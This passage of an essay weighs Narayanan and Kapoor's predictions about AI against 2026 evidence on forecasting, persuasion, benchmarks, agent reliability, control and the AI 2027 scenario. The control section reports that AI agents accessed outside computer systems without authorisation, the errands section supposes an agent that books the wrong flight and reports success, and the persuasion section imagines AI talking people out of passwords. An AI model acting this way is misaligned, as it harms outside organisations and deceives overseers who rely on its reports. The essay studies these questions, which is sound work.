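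Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams forecast better, and that some questions were on topics such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. Its objections still matter because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is specifically about geopolitics and applies most strongly to teams.

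An AI can also do well on some ForecastBench questions by copying the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, because the benchmark shows entrants that price. An AI that matches experts on these questions may therefore only be repeating what traders already believe. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the prices, and that none demonstrably did better.

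AI has roughly caught up with expert forecasters but hasn't clearly beaten them, so the prediction still holds as worded. The reasoning behind it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that human slowness matters in few real tasks, but the forecaster working with Preseen thinks speed is AI's main advantage. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board. A human team without time for such research may be further from the limit of what anyone can predict than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

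The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new superforecaster round in autumn 2026. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets AI, expert and community forecasts side by side, so readers can compare them as events unfold. Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years. Even a clear AI win on ordinary questions wouldn't settle how well it handles harder conditional ones that policymakers often ask, such as how a new law would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still think it trails the best people at them.

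### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted this kind of evidence in advance, since people often give to charity anyway. A donor has less money afterwards but may be glad she gave it. On this view, AI's success in raising donations is weak evidence of whether it could persuade a bank clerk to hand over a password.

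But the caveat concerns only whether giving harms the donor, and doesn't explain why AI did so much better than professional persuaders. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected human persuaders to be near the limit of persuasion, and the canvassers evidently weren't. People presumably resist harmful requests more strongly, but it isn't obvious why this resistance would help them more against an AI than against a skilled person.

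A fairer test would give people something to protect. Participants could receive £50 and a password, and keep the money only if they kept the password secret. An AI would try to get the password from some of them, and an experienced salesman would try with the others. This would help show whether people were being generous or acting against their own interests, though losing £50 is still much less serious than a clerk losing their job.

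### Benchmarks and construct validity

In Asterisk, the two teams wrote that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate in the next few years. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might saturate benchmarks including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and every version of ARC-AGI, which uses unfamiliar puzzles.

Progress has been fast enough to make this look likely. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared that the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics, was saturated. That month the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing information. So whether AI has saturated that benchmark depends partly on which software people think should count.

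*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what people use it to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's bar exam example was a complaint about construct validity, and they make the same complaint about a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%, but the question defines parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI could pass those exams without being able to run a laboratory.

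Benchmark scores can be badly misleading, as with SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real programs. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. A model that had memorized the expected answer could therefore score higher than one that fixed the bug in a different but equally good way.

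Construct validity is also a problem for sceptics. If a benchmark is a poor measure of usefulness, low scores on it are poor evidence that AI isn't useful.

AI's effect on the economy can't settle whether the benchmarks are valid. In a discussion in his newsletter, Second Thoughts, Newman put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion in 2026. He called this extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but low for systems as powerful as the benchmarks imply. Revenue could be low because the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, or because AI is that capable but customers are slow to use it. Uplift studies can help distinguish between these explanations because they measure how much AI helps professionals who use it.

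### Everyday errands

The two teams' doubts about whether AI will book flights reliably by the end of 2029 concern rare errors, which an average score can't measure. Suppose two agents each book 95 flights out of 100 correctly. The first stops and asks for help with the remaining five, while the second books the wrong city and reports success. Both score 95%, but a company could trust only the first to arrange its travel.

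Well-known measures of AI agents can improve quickly without showing that agents have become dependable. METR's measure of task length, for example, requires agents to succeed only about half the time. Agents' abilities also remain uneven. According to Telling the Future, forecasting agents can do a week's research in half an hour but still can't read some webpages that people read easily. Developers may fix that fault soon, but to test the prediction they would have to run agents on thousands of ordinary errands, on websites the agents hadn't practised on, and record the worst failures as well as the average result.

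### Control

Narayanan and Kapoor expected the market, with help from regulation, to restrain poorly controlled AI because it would be "too error prone to make business sense". In 2026, agents at leading AI laboratories accessed external computer systems without authorisation, mostly during training or testing, and pauses in training followed.

Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view can see the pauses as a result of the predicted pressure. A company that stops training loses time while its rivals keep going, so the companies must have thought that continuing would be worse. On this reading, they slowed down to improve their controls after AI failed in a way that embarrassed them, much as engineers ground an aircraft after finding a fault.

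A critic would reply that the companies acted only after their agents had got out. The essay recommends limiting agents to the access they need, but even AI's own developers did not reliably do this. A pause also restrains a company only temporarily.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes how American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, because workers and customers suffered most of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor write that these races ended when regulation made companies pay for that harm. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim similarly suffers much of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning therefore implies that market forces would be weak here, and the incidents support their case for regulation more than their confidence in the market.

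The incidents are a bigger problem for another of their claims, that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development. These agents affected outsiders before any customer had used them. The incidents don't yet refute the claim, because it says "mainly" and a few incidents can't show where most of the risk lies. But even if a hospital waits ten years to adopt AI, a system that no hospital has bought could still attack it.

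The prediction about market forces is still open because it concerns competition between companies over a longer period. It would look much stronger if customers moved to the companies with the best controls, and wrong if companies that paused fell behind those that didn't.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

In February 2026 the *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario and found that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace it had described. The scenario overestimated the pace of AI progress, whereas Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that top forecasters have underestimated it every year.

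If AI progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace from April 2025 onward, superhuman programmers would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence in about May 2029 instead of December 2027. Superintelligence would still arrive before the scenario authors' median dates for strong AGI.

But stretching the dates assumes that everything slows by the same amount, and in the scenario most of the speed comes from AI speeding up its own research. In Second Thoughts, Newman argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Research speed-up, which he considered the forecast's most important part, scored only 17%.

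Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this figure is easy to misread because they had changed their minds about the starting point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they had thought AI was making research 20% faster in April 2025 and expected this to reach 32% by early 2026. They later decide that the April figure was really 12% and that it has since risen to 22%. The speed-up has then grown by 2 of the expected 12 points (17%) if measured from the original 20%, but by 10 points (83%) if measured from the corrected 12%. A low figure can therefore reflect a wrong starting point as well as slow progress.

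In their reply to the charge that progress was only 17% as fast as expected, they still concede that at the end of 2025 AI was speeding up research only about as much as they had thought it was in April. That puts this part of the scenario roughly eight months behind. The speed-up is the most important number in the grading but also one of the least certain, since nobody can observe it directly and Lifland describes it as an educated guess.

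The scenario's financial predictions have been more accurate. In the February grading, revenue and company valuations had progressed at an average of 80% of the expected pace, though valuations alone were at only 44%. By the time of the exchange, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland. Valuations were now close to the $1 trillion the scenario gives for the leading company in April 2026, a figure that triples by December in the scenario. Kokotajlo considers revenue good evidence of what AI can do in the real world. It is weaker evidence about AI's effect on research, since customers may pay for a system that writes letters or code even if it doesn't speed up the search for better AI.

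One of Newman's readers pointed out that *AI 2027* tells two stories. In one, AI improves much as before until early 2027, and in the other it suddenly takes over most office work. Getting the first roughly right makes the second at most slightly more likely, because the second requires research to speed up enormously and the resulting AI to be good at ordinary jobs. Lifland expects useful evidence before strong AGI arrives, but worries that people will overlook it because none of it will be obvious.

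The scenario's next large prediction about research is that AI will triple the speed of research on algorithms by January 2027. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen around the end of 2027.
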